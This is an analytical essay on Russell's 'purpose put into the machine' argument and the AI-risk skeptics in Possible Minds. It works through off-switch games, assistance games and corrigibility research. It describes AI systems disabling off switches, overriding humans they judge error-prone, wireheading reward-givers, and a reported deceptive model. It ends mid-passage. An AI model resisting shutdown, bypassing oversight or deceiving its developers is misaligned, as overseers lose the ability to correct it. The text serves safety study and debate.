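# Stuart Russell's "The Purpose Put Into the Machine" and the AI-risk skeptics in Possible Minds

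## Wiener's warning, the 2019 anthology and its reviewers

Penguin Press published John Brockman's *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays on artificial intelligence, in February 2019. Brockman, a literary agent and the founder of the website Edge.org, asked scientists, engineers, philosophers and a few people from the art world to respond to Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book about machines and society. Wiener (1894–1964), an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines control themselves through feedback.

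Three contributors took positions that are hard to reconcile. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a very capable machine with a badly specified objective could work against people and resist being switched off. He had written on AI for Edge.org before, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard, called that fear chimerical, arguing that engineers test what they build and open societies correct their mistakes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, worried that software already in use is insecure and that companies use it to exploit the people who depend on it.

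In this debate, an *objective* is what a machine's builders set it to achieve, such as a goal, a score or a reward. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a pile of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective. *Value alignment* means making a machine's objective match what people want. The factory lacks it because its objective is the number of bottles, which was only a stand-in for the money the owner wanted. A *superintelligence* is a machine that makes better decisions than humans across most real-world tasks. The factory could fail without one, but Russell is concerned with a superintelligent optimizer whose objective is still a stand-in for what people want.

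### The project behind the book

Brockman described how the book came about in his introduction. The introduction also appears in a pre-publication manuscript that the document archive Epstein Exposed posted under the book's earlier title, *Deep Thinking* (2025), from a release by the US House Oversight Committee. The composer John Cage had given Brockman Wiener's more technical *Cybernetics* in the 1960s, but Brockman did not read *The Human Use of Human Beings* until the spring of 2016, when he was shocked by how much of it fitted the present. That September he met some of the future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. After further dinners and discussions in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he commissioned the essays, leaving each writer free to mention Wiener or not. He also asked them to think about Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird"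 and the parable of the blind men and the elephant.

Brockman wanted disagreement, and the publisher used it to sell the book. Its description grouped Russell with the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn as people deeply concerned about AI, and contrasted them with Brooks, Pinker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The grouping is a little misleading because Brooks is worried too. In the line that Brockman picked out from his essay, Brooks fears that the situation is "much more pernicious than even [Wiener's] worst imagined fears". He resembles Pinker mostly in not being very worried about superintelligence.

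### Wiener's two warnings

Wiener warned of two different dangers and also revised the book, so it matters which edition a quotation comes from.

Wiener first feared what people would do with machines. George Dyson, a historian of technology who also contributed to the anthology, found in the angrier 1950 edition a prediction of a "threatening new Fascism dependent on the machine à gouverner", or machine for governing. Wiener attacked Marxists, Jesuits, the FBI, financiers and the heads of great laboratories, whom he compared to bishops. On Dyson's reading, Wiener thought the danger was that humans would treat other humans like machines, not that machines would become like humans. According to Brockman, Wiener's peers pressed him to tone the book down, and the milder 1954 edition dropped the original closing chapter, "Voices of Rigidity".

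Wiener gave his own reason in the revised text. Since the first edition, he had attended two big meetings with business managers and found many of them alert to the social dangers, so he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". He still described industrialists as having few inhibitions about taking all the profit out of an industry and leaving the public to deal with the damage. He also called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labor, with which human workers would have to compete.

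The second fear, of the machine's own decisions, also appears in the revised text, in a chapter on communication machines. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. He compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee, the spirit in the bottle from the *Arabian Nights*. Such a machine will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they would accept.

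Pinker ends his essay by quoting a sentence from a few paragraphs before the djinnee, in which Wiener traces the danger to "what man makes of" the machine and not to the machine itself. In the chapter, that sentence leads straight into Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines conquer mankind by using men as their organs, so it is less reassuring than it sounds out of context. Wiener wrote that he was underlining Butler's warning, but he added at once that nobody should take Butler's foresight too seriously, so Pinker is not simply reversing his meaning. The chapter ends by extending the word "machine" to bureaus, armies and corporations, which Wiener called machines of flesh and blood. This connects his two fears, because in both cases people hand over a decision without asking on what principles the new decision-maker will act.

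In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) supported the djinnee comparison with a working example, IBM's checkers programs, which learned from the games they played. He did not name the programmer, but the philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) connects Wiener's worry with Arthur Samuel's program in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of the anthology for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*.

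Wiener described the simplest kind of game-playing machine as one whose programmer gives numerical weights to things like pieces gained or lost, command of the pieces and mobility. The machine scores every legal move by those weights and plays the one with the highest score. Its opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time to work out, from the record of past games, which weighting would have correlated best with winning. It then plays on with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers programs could beat their programmers, but they stayed clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy at every stage.

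Wiener thought this refuted the comfortable idea that a machine can only put out what somebody put in. The programmer supplied the objective, winning at checkers, but not the weights or the play that surprised him.

Wiener then argued that people control things by feedback, seeing what is happening and correcting it. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, an off switch may be useless even when it is within reach, because nobody knows in time that they should press it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also doubted that a servant could be both perfectly clever and perfectly obedient, and pointed to the Greek philosopher-slaves who must often have controlled their Roman masters.

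The paper's most alarming case is a machine trained for nuclear war. No one could train it on real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation. Wiener therefore warns that people had better make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and Russell's essay takes its title from that sentence.

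Wiener's warning applies to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and its actions are irrevocable. If people can interfere, a wrong purpose is a nuisance they can fix. Much of the later quarrel is about this condition. Pinker's point about testing implies that no machine built by sensible people will meet it. Russell's point about the off switch is a reason to think that a capable enough machine will.

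Pinker, like Russell, had read Wiener's warnings. In his chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he quotes the djinnee passage and identifies it as what people now call the value-alignment problem. He also quotes the line about a new Fascism, which he too assigns to the "darker, 1950 edition". He argues that Wiener's defense of an open society is in tension with his dread of runaway technology, because a society with good channels of feedback can tame its technology. Pinker accepts the defense of an open society but not the dread. Selinger reports that Brooks thought Wiener could not have foreseen the commercial internet and so had no blueprint to offer, but admired his moral leadership in criticizing corporations and the military and refusing their money.

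### The reviews

Kirkus Reviews recommended the book as the best introduction to its subject. It said Wiener mainly feared that powerful men would use technology as a tool of oppression, and failed to predict that the technology itself might become the main worry. This fairly describes the tone of the 1950 edition, and Pinker likewise thought that most of that book's moral energy went into denouncing authoritarians. But it is wrong about Wiener, since the djinnee and the checkers paper are about the danger of the technology itself. Kirkus covered Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek in a single sentence, saying that they fear a machine that shares the human goal of self-preservation, disables its off switch and looks after its own interests. This gets Russell's point backwards. He argues that the machine stays on because it cannot achieve its objective when it is off, not because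 it has a human wish to live.

Mind Matters' *Possible Minds?* (2019) similarly presented Wiener as worried about the grief people would inflict on each other with AI, and described Chinese surveillance as his fear coming true. The site belongs to a center committed to the view that human beings are exceptional, and the article raised the possibility that thinking machines are impossible because reasoning is not calculation. It did not discuss Russell's argument, which this objection would not weaken much. Russell needs only a machine that is very good at choosing actions that score well. Samuel's program beat him at checkers by adjusting weights, which is calculation, and whether it was thinking made no difference to who won.

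Reviewers also raised energy as a limit. Indrė Žliobaitė focused on it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Rich Lord of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, quoted by Mind Matters, compared the 85,000 watts drawn by IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning computer, Watson, with the brain's 20. In 2019, that gap of more than 4,000 times was a decent reason to doubt that machines would soon match people without using far more energy. It has no bearing on what a machine with a bad objective would do once it had enough energy to run.

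Selinger was the harshest of the reviewers on Pinker. He called Pinker's optimism "decidedly Pollyannaish", chiefly because of Pinker's views on surveillance. Selinger argued that cameras that once only recorded were turning into systems that analyze people in real time, and that rational argument would not settle the matter when the two sides dispute what a rational response is. He was equally critical of Tallinn for calling ordinary social concerns about AI parochial, and he wanted much more discussion of corporate power. He cited the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's idea that when technology executives imagine an AI pursuing one goal at any cost, they are describing their own companies. This may well be true of the executives, but it only explains why the fear appeals to them and doesn't show whether the fear is correct.

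Kelsey Piper reviewed the anthology for Vox together with Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), which put similar questions to 23 experts. Edge's extract from the review, *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), includes her list of contributors, with Russell and Pinker among them, and Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* quotes the review's main passage. Piper wrote that almost everyone in the two books agreed on which questions were important but disagreed on nearly everything else, down to basic definitions. Surveys of experts put the arrival of AI with human-level problem-solving anywhere from 20 years to two centuries away. Piper thought the contributors were at best blind men feeling the same elephant, a parable Brockman himself uses, and at worst walking into a deadly mistake because they did not treat their colleagues' disagreement as the "concerning sign" it was.

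Her argument cannot show that Russell is right. But it weakens Pinker's position more than Russell's, because one can take precautions against a danger while unsure of it, but needs some confidence to call it chimerical. Pinker would probably answer with a remark that Brockman quotes when introducing Pinker's essay, that disaster scenarios are easy to invent in "the probability-free zone of our imaginations". If so, the fact that some clever people have imagined a catastrophe is weak evidence of danger.

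Kenneth Cukier weighed Russell's argument against Pinker's more fully than the other reviewers did, in a review essay for *Foreign Affairs* that Edge (2019) excerpted in June. He explained Russell's King Midas problem, named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. He found the stock example of a machine that turns the whole earth into a paper-clip factory ludicrous. He also presented Pinker's reply that such scenarios refute themselves, and agreed with him that prophecies of doom leave out laws, norms and institutions. Cukier still argued that the designers of AI should build in safety from the start, because the engineers who created the internet had neglected to build strong security into its protocols and the world was still suffering the consequences. He was sympathetic to Russell's remedy, which is for engineers to build machines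 that are deliberately uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them.

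## Russell's argument against fixed objectives, and his remedy

Most of Russell's essay explains why AI needs the remedy that Cukier liked, which comes at the end. Russell argued that AI researchers study how a machine can achieve an objective but take the objective itself as given. Economists, statisticians and control engineers do much the same, and he thought none of these fields had much to offer on how to choose the objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called this approach the "standard model" of AI and said it was a mistake. It takes a reasonable definition of human intelligence, success at achieving one's own objectives, and applies it to machines, which ought to achieve our objectives instead.

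### Why a fixed objective goes wrong

People cannot write down everything they care about. A passenger gives a self-driving car a destination, but its engineers have to build the rule against hitting pedestrians into the steering algorithms, because the car has no information that pedestrians don't want to be hit. Engineers can add such rules for the things they think of, but the King Midas problem arises when they overlook something people care about.

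If an objective gives no weight to something, a machine optimizing for that objective will use it up for even a tiny gain in score. Russell imagined an AI system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and experiments on the entire human population. Another, told to de-acidify the oceans, uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect. These examples are a bit cartoonish, but the same problem arises whenever a machine can better meet its objective by sacrificing something omitted from it, and is powerful enough to do so. Russell therefore expects the problem to get worse as machines improve.

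Russell gave a more familiar example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Social media companies use algorithms that choose posts to maximize clicks. The algorithms can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell wrote that the algorithms will learn to do the second, and that this may be contributing to extremism. The mechanism is plausible, but the only evidence he cited for it was a *Wired* article he had co-written.

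The last step comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any objective has reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the objective if it is off. Disabling the off switch is therefore a useful subgoal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, expresses this algebraically. Suppose that an action is worth U, and that the robot treats the human's hand on the switch as a random event that lets the action go ahead with probability p. Waiting for the human is then worth pU. If U is positive, acting at once is worth U, which is at least as much. If U is negative, the robot does best by switching itself off and getting 0. The robot gains nothing by waiting in either case. The argument assumes that the machine can reason about its own switch. Samuel's checkers program, which also had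 a fixed objective, could not do this because it searched only over moves on a board.

### Four dismissals

Russell then took up the usual reasons for not worrying. One is that people can just switch the machine off. He replied that this is like saying there is no risk of losing to AlphaGo, the champion Go program, because one only has to make the right moves. This is a good answer if the machine is already better than people at anticipating what people will do, but it does not show that a weaker machine would be hard to turn off.

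Others say that human-level AI is impossible. Russell compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. One anecdote doesn't show how often experts are wrong about such things, but Russell only needed to show that betting everything on their being right is unwise.

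Russell answered those who think it is too soon to worry by saying that the right time depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. Nobody, he argued, would ignore an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2067. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a closer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also rejected the charge of Luddism, since it would apply to Turing, Wiener and Bill Gates. He compared people who raise AI risks to nuclear engineers, who are not "anti-physics" when they ask for control of the fission reaction.

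### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell looked for a problem that would leave people happy with the result no matter how well a machine solved it. Rewarding the machine whenever a person approves of its behavior fails this test, because the best solution for a powerful enough machine is to take control of the person and force them to keep giving rewards. Researchers call this wireheading.

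Russell proposes that the machine should try to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives as fully as possible, while starting out uncertain what those preferences are. It would learn about them from human behavior, including every choice recorded in a book or on film. He expects companies to have commercial reasons to get this right early, because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy the industry.

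Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine can still learn more about what people want. Otherwise, it can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as though it were a fixed objective. The chance to gather evidence gives it a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Russell and his colleagues call the resulting problem an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The 2019 essay uses an older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

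In the essay's example, a human named Harriet likes paper clips and staples. If she has p paper clips and s staples, her happiness is θp + (1−θ)s, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she prefers paper clips. Her θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Robby the robot does not know θ and considers every value equally likely. Harriet first makes two items as a demonstration. Robby then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

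If Harriet were alone she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her against 1 for one of each. But Robby would take two staples as a sign that she wants staples, and would make 90 of them. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, while 50 of each are worth 50. She does better to give up the 0.02 and make one of each. Her totals, counting the demonstration, are:

| Harriet makes | Robby then makes | Total value to Harriet | With θ = 0.49 |
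|---|---|---|---|
| Two paper clips | 90 paper clips | 92θ | 45.08 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1−θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |

One of each is her best move when 51 is at least 92θ and at least 92(1−θ). The first condition gives θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554. The second gives θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446. Robby can work this out too, so his responses make sense. When he sees one of each, he knows θ is close to a half, so 90 of either item would be worth only about 45. When he sees two staples, he knows θ is below 0.446. θ then averages about 0.223, so 90 staples are worth about 70 on average.

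Robby has to know that Harriet is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed what can happen when a robot misses this. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. Shape A requires the next block to go on the side, while shape B allows it on the side or on top. The person wants A and puts a block on the side. A robot that assumes the person is working alone sees a move that fits both shapes. If it initially gave A probability b, it now gives A at most 2b/(1+b), so a robot that started at 0.25 reaches at most 0.4 and goes on to build B. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the wrong shape. A robot that expects to be taught interprets the side block as a signal that the person wants A.

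### The off switch, with numbers

The off-switch game applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. It waits, without any special rule about obedience, because the human has information it lacks and pressing the switch prevents a mistake by the robot's own standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be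 either good or bad.

The gain disappears when the robot is certain. If it assigns probability 1 to the good case, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and any small drawback to waiting makes acting the better choice.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 6(1−e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. With an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 5, still well above the 2 from acting. At 40 percent the robot is indifferent, and at 50 percent waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better to bypass the human. More generally, if the robot gives the good case a probability p of at least one half, waiting beats acting by 10(1−p−e). The robot therefore waits only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95 percent sure will override anyone who errs more than one time in 20, and a completely certain robot will override anyone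 who errs at all.

People would sometimes want a robot to ignore an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident about what people want will also ignore competent adults who try to switch it off. Making the robot extremely unsure doesn't solve the problem, because it becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

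Later papers dropped some of the simplifying assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics determine its choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objected that the robot in the original game never learns anyone's preferences. The paper added learning and found that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Standard neural networks, which output a single prediction, do not do this. So although the paper criticizes the original game, its result supports Russell's case against the standard model.

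### The difficulties Russell admits

Human behavior is poor evidence of human preferences, because people are inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in what they can compute. A robot that assumed people were perfectly rational would wrongly conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. Russell says robots will need much better models of how people think, so his remedy depends on a branch of psychology that does not exist yet.

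People's preferences also conflict, so a robot that serves many people has to weigh some against others, and philosophers have argued for millennia about how to do that. Some people enjoy the suffering of others. Russell suggested that robots might give such preferences no weight, which seems right, but a designer would then have to specify in advance which preferences count as cruel. The remedy was meant to need as few of these built-in value judgments as possible.

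In *If We Succeed*, Russell added that people's preferences change, so a machine that must satisfy them might gradually mold them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He saw this problem in social media, and a machine's uncertainty about people's current preferences does not obviously prevent it.

### Criticisms and replies

The most direct criticism is that the machine may be uncertain about the wrong things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) described a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both numbers are above 1, so the robot chooses the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ, and it ignores an order to shut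 down as well. The disaster needs both the error and θ = 1, which happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch fixes this example. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey concluded that the switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it. He thought such a design was quite feasible within CIRL, so his paper is more an amendment than a refutation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. I don't think the amendment is minor, though,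 because the theorem guarantees a working switch when the robot's model of people is sound, and people need the switch most when the model is wrong.

Russell also helped find the next problem, which is that the original game assumes the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant doesn't know the version, but it can see whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

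If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of it, can make the assistant defer less.

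One reply is that this assistant bypasses the human for her own good, and that it can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed. This is somewhat reassuring when there are only two kinds of code, but much less so when a machine observes far more than anyone could read. The human also can't easily tell a helpful bypass from a harmful one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of utility functions that guarantee the assistant accepts correction in an adapted version of this game.

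Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another gap: in their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presses this point and conjectures that real machines will usually have settled goals anyway, leaving little of the uncertainty the theorem requires. It acknowledges rival views. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed machines with no preference between longer and shorter runs, which would not need to be uncertain about their objectives. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that rewarding deference in training may make it stable.

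For years there was also the practical objection that nobody could solve assistance games of any size. The robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the human, and earlier studies mostly used small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game *Minecraft* without seeing the plans, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. When they used a standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns by trial and error, most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan.

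With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and cut the human's block-placing and block-breaking actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 to the human expert. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed others like them.

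This is good evidence against the claim that assistance games are hopelessly hard to compute. It is weaker evidence for the remedy as a whole, because each participant had an exact blueprint and nobody's wishes conflicted or changed. The researchers also sketched a version for chatbots, in which a language model would judge success from a written description of the user's task that the assistant would not see. Whoever wrote the description could still leave something out, as Midas did.

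### How urgent Russell thinks it is

Russell's case in 2019 did not depend on superintelligence being near. Three years later, in *If We Succeed*, he wrote that general-purpose AI was not close and would require conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He also thought the field would probably move back over the coming decade from pure deep learning toward systems built on logic and probability.

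By 2026 Russell sounded much bleaker than in his 2019 essay, which offered an approach that "may work". In June the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) described him warning that humanity was losing control of AI. When OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, he commented, "I think it's about time." The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which carried this remark, attributes the claim in its headline to Russell.

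In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, which Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported in November, Russell again proposed machines that remain uncertain about their goals. He added that when these machines lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. His most pressing warning, though, was that within a year, models anyone can download might be powerful enough to help users make biological weapons once they had removed the safeguards. Assistance games offer little protection against a user who can rewrite the machine, and in 2022 Russell was already pessimistic about enforcement, given how badly the world has done at stopping malware. He now suggests that manufacturers build into their chips a security lock that users cannot remove.

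## Why Pinker and Brooks worry about other things

Russell's chip lock is a technical response to the misuse of technology. Pinker, by contrast, argues in his chapter that a society's freedom and safety depend much more on its norms, laws and institutions than on its technology.

Pinker takes his account of politics from Wiener's idea of feedback. In a healthy society, what ordinary people notice and say reaches those in charge and changes what they do, while in an unhealthy one the authorities fall back on dogma and impose control. He thinks norms and institutions are causes as real as weather or weapons, because they are information, spread across many brains, that regulates how people behave. He thinks their influence is why dark predictions about technology keep failing.

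### The surveillance example

Pinker applies the thesis to surveillance before he turns to AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because the only use he could imagine for it was government eavesdropping. Pinker reasons that if technology drove repression, Western societies should have become less free as their machines improved. But the auto-da-fé dates from the time of quills and inkwells. Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism when the most advanced technology was the wireless. In the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, hundreds of liberal writers and scholars lost jobs or standing. Yet by 2019, television comedians were ridiculing the US president every night.

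Countries differ in the same way. Western countries at the technological frontier score highest on indexes of democracy and human rights, while many backward strongman states jail or kill their critics. Pinker explains that better technology adds little to a government's power to repress dissent because a dissident has to reach many people to matter, and any channel he uses, even word of mouth, ties him to a network that the police can trace. Dictators can also make citizens inform on each other by punishing those who don't. Rich democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but they haven't because their citizens wouldn't accept it.

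This is good evidence that surveillance technology doesn't by itself make a free country unfree, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference to a government that already wants to repress people. Countries with liberal institutions also tended to get rich and invent things, so comparing countries can't separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of the technology. One would have to compare the same regime with and without the technology. Pinker grants that one can imagine the worst tyrants with the best machines, but he thinks vigilance should be directed at the laws. He would rather see civil libertarians attack vague criminal statutes, under which, according to the lawyer Harvey Silverglate, Americans unwittingly commit three felonies a day.

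### Pinker's case on AI

Pinker distinguishes between the fear that machines might set out to dominate people and the fear that they might ruin people by accident while pursuing a goal people gave them. He dismisses both as fanciful.

Pinker argues against the fear that AI will dominate people. He says intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting something. In his account, humans also like to beat rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition, whereas engineered systems did not. Russell could accept nearly all of this, since the machine he describes resists shutdown only as a means to whatever objective it has.

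Pinker also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. He describes it as a set of gadgets, each holding knowledge about how to do something in some domain. People acquire knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, which they can do only as fast as events unfold. A faster computer will not make the patients in a drug trial recover or relapse sooner. He thinks the doom stories confuse AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real machine would also need people to build its processors, power supply and robot bodies. Without their help, he says, it would be an impotent brain in a vat.

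Pinker's answer to the accidental version bears most directly on Russell. In one such story, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker says these stories refute themselves because they require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but idiotic enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to see what the request meant. He adds that balancing conflicting goals is not an extra part that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context.

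Pinker's argument is better than its mocking tone suggests. If he is right, competence and good sense come together, so a machine powerful enough to flood a town would also be the least likely to misread a request. A machine that did misread requests would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then put it in charge of a dam. The argument also assumes that a machine that understands what people want will act on it, and Russell and Pinker later disagree about this.

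Pinker then points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing rules, devices and designs in response. Pinker asks why the same societies would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. The decline is impressive, but this method works best on accidents that are frequent and small enough to learn from.

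### The AI of 2019 and the AI of 2026

Pinker also thought people were taking a wave of hype too seriously. He called each AI system of 2019 an idiot savant, restricted to problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, gigantic training sets, an immediate and precise measure of success, and an unchanging environment. The problems also had to require "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning."

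Most of that description is now false. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, is a clear case of stepwise, hierarchical and abstract reasoning.

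The same has happened in software. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Pinker's remark about precise measures of success has held up better than the rest. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. But METR also found that models are improving at work that is hard to score.

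The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks the 2019 passage began a habit. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls a 2022 debate about whether larger language models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one. By his account, Pinker guessed they would keep failing, and GPT-4 then did such sums easily. In 2023, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that progress would be exponential. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), who took part in the debate, described Pinker's side as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and his own as more impressed by its abilities.

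Alexander is right about the forecasts, but this damages some of the chapter's arguments more than others. Only the argument about hype rested wholly on the 2019 description. The picture of intelligence as a box of separate gadgets rested on it in part, and is now weaker. Alexander points out that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in those skills. This makes intelligence look more like one general ability than Pinker allowed, though it doesn't make it a magic fluid.

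His claim about the pace of the world never depended on machines being weak, and the Navier–Stokes proof is only weak evidence against it, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Ten thousand agents still cannot finish a month-long cell culture in 88 hours. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motive didn't depend on weak machines either, nor did his point that engineers test what they build. If balancing goals and grasping intentions are part of intelligence, stronger models should understand people better, and so far they do. Chatbots now usually work out what a loosely worded request means, which 2019's systems could not do reliably. But Pinker can no longer say, as he could in 2019, that the machines in the stories are nowhere in sight and that safety norms therefore have decades to catch up.

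### Brooks's two dangers

Rodney Brooks's chapter in the anthology, *The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into*, is about ordinary software and does not discuss Russell's argument. Brooks thinks Wiener did not foresee the trouble because he saw the world as a physicist does, in continuous quantities. Modern computing came from Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who worked with strings of symbols. Even they did not foresee two developments that Brooks considers great threats to society.

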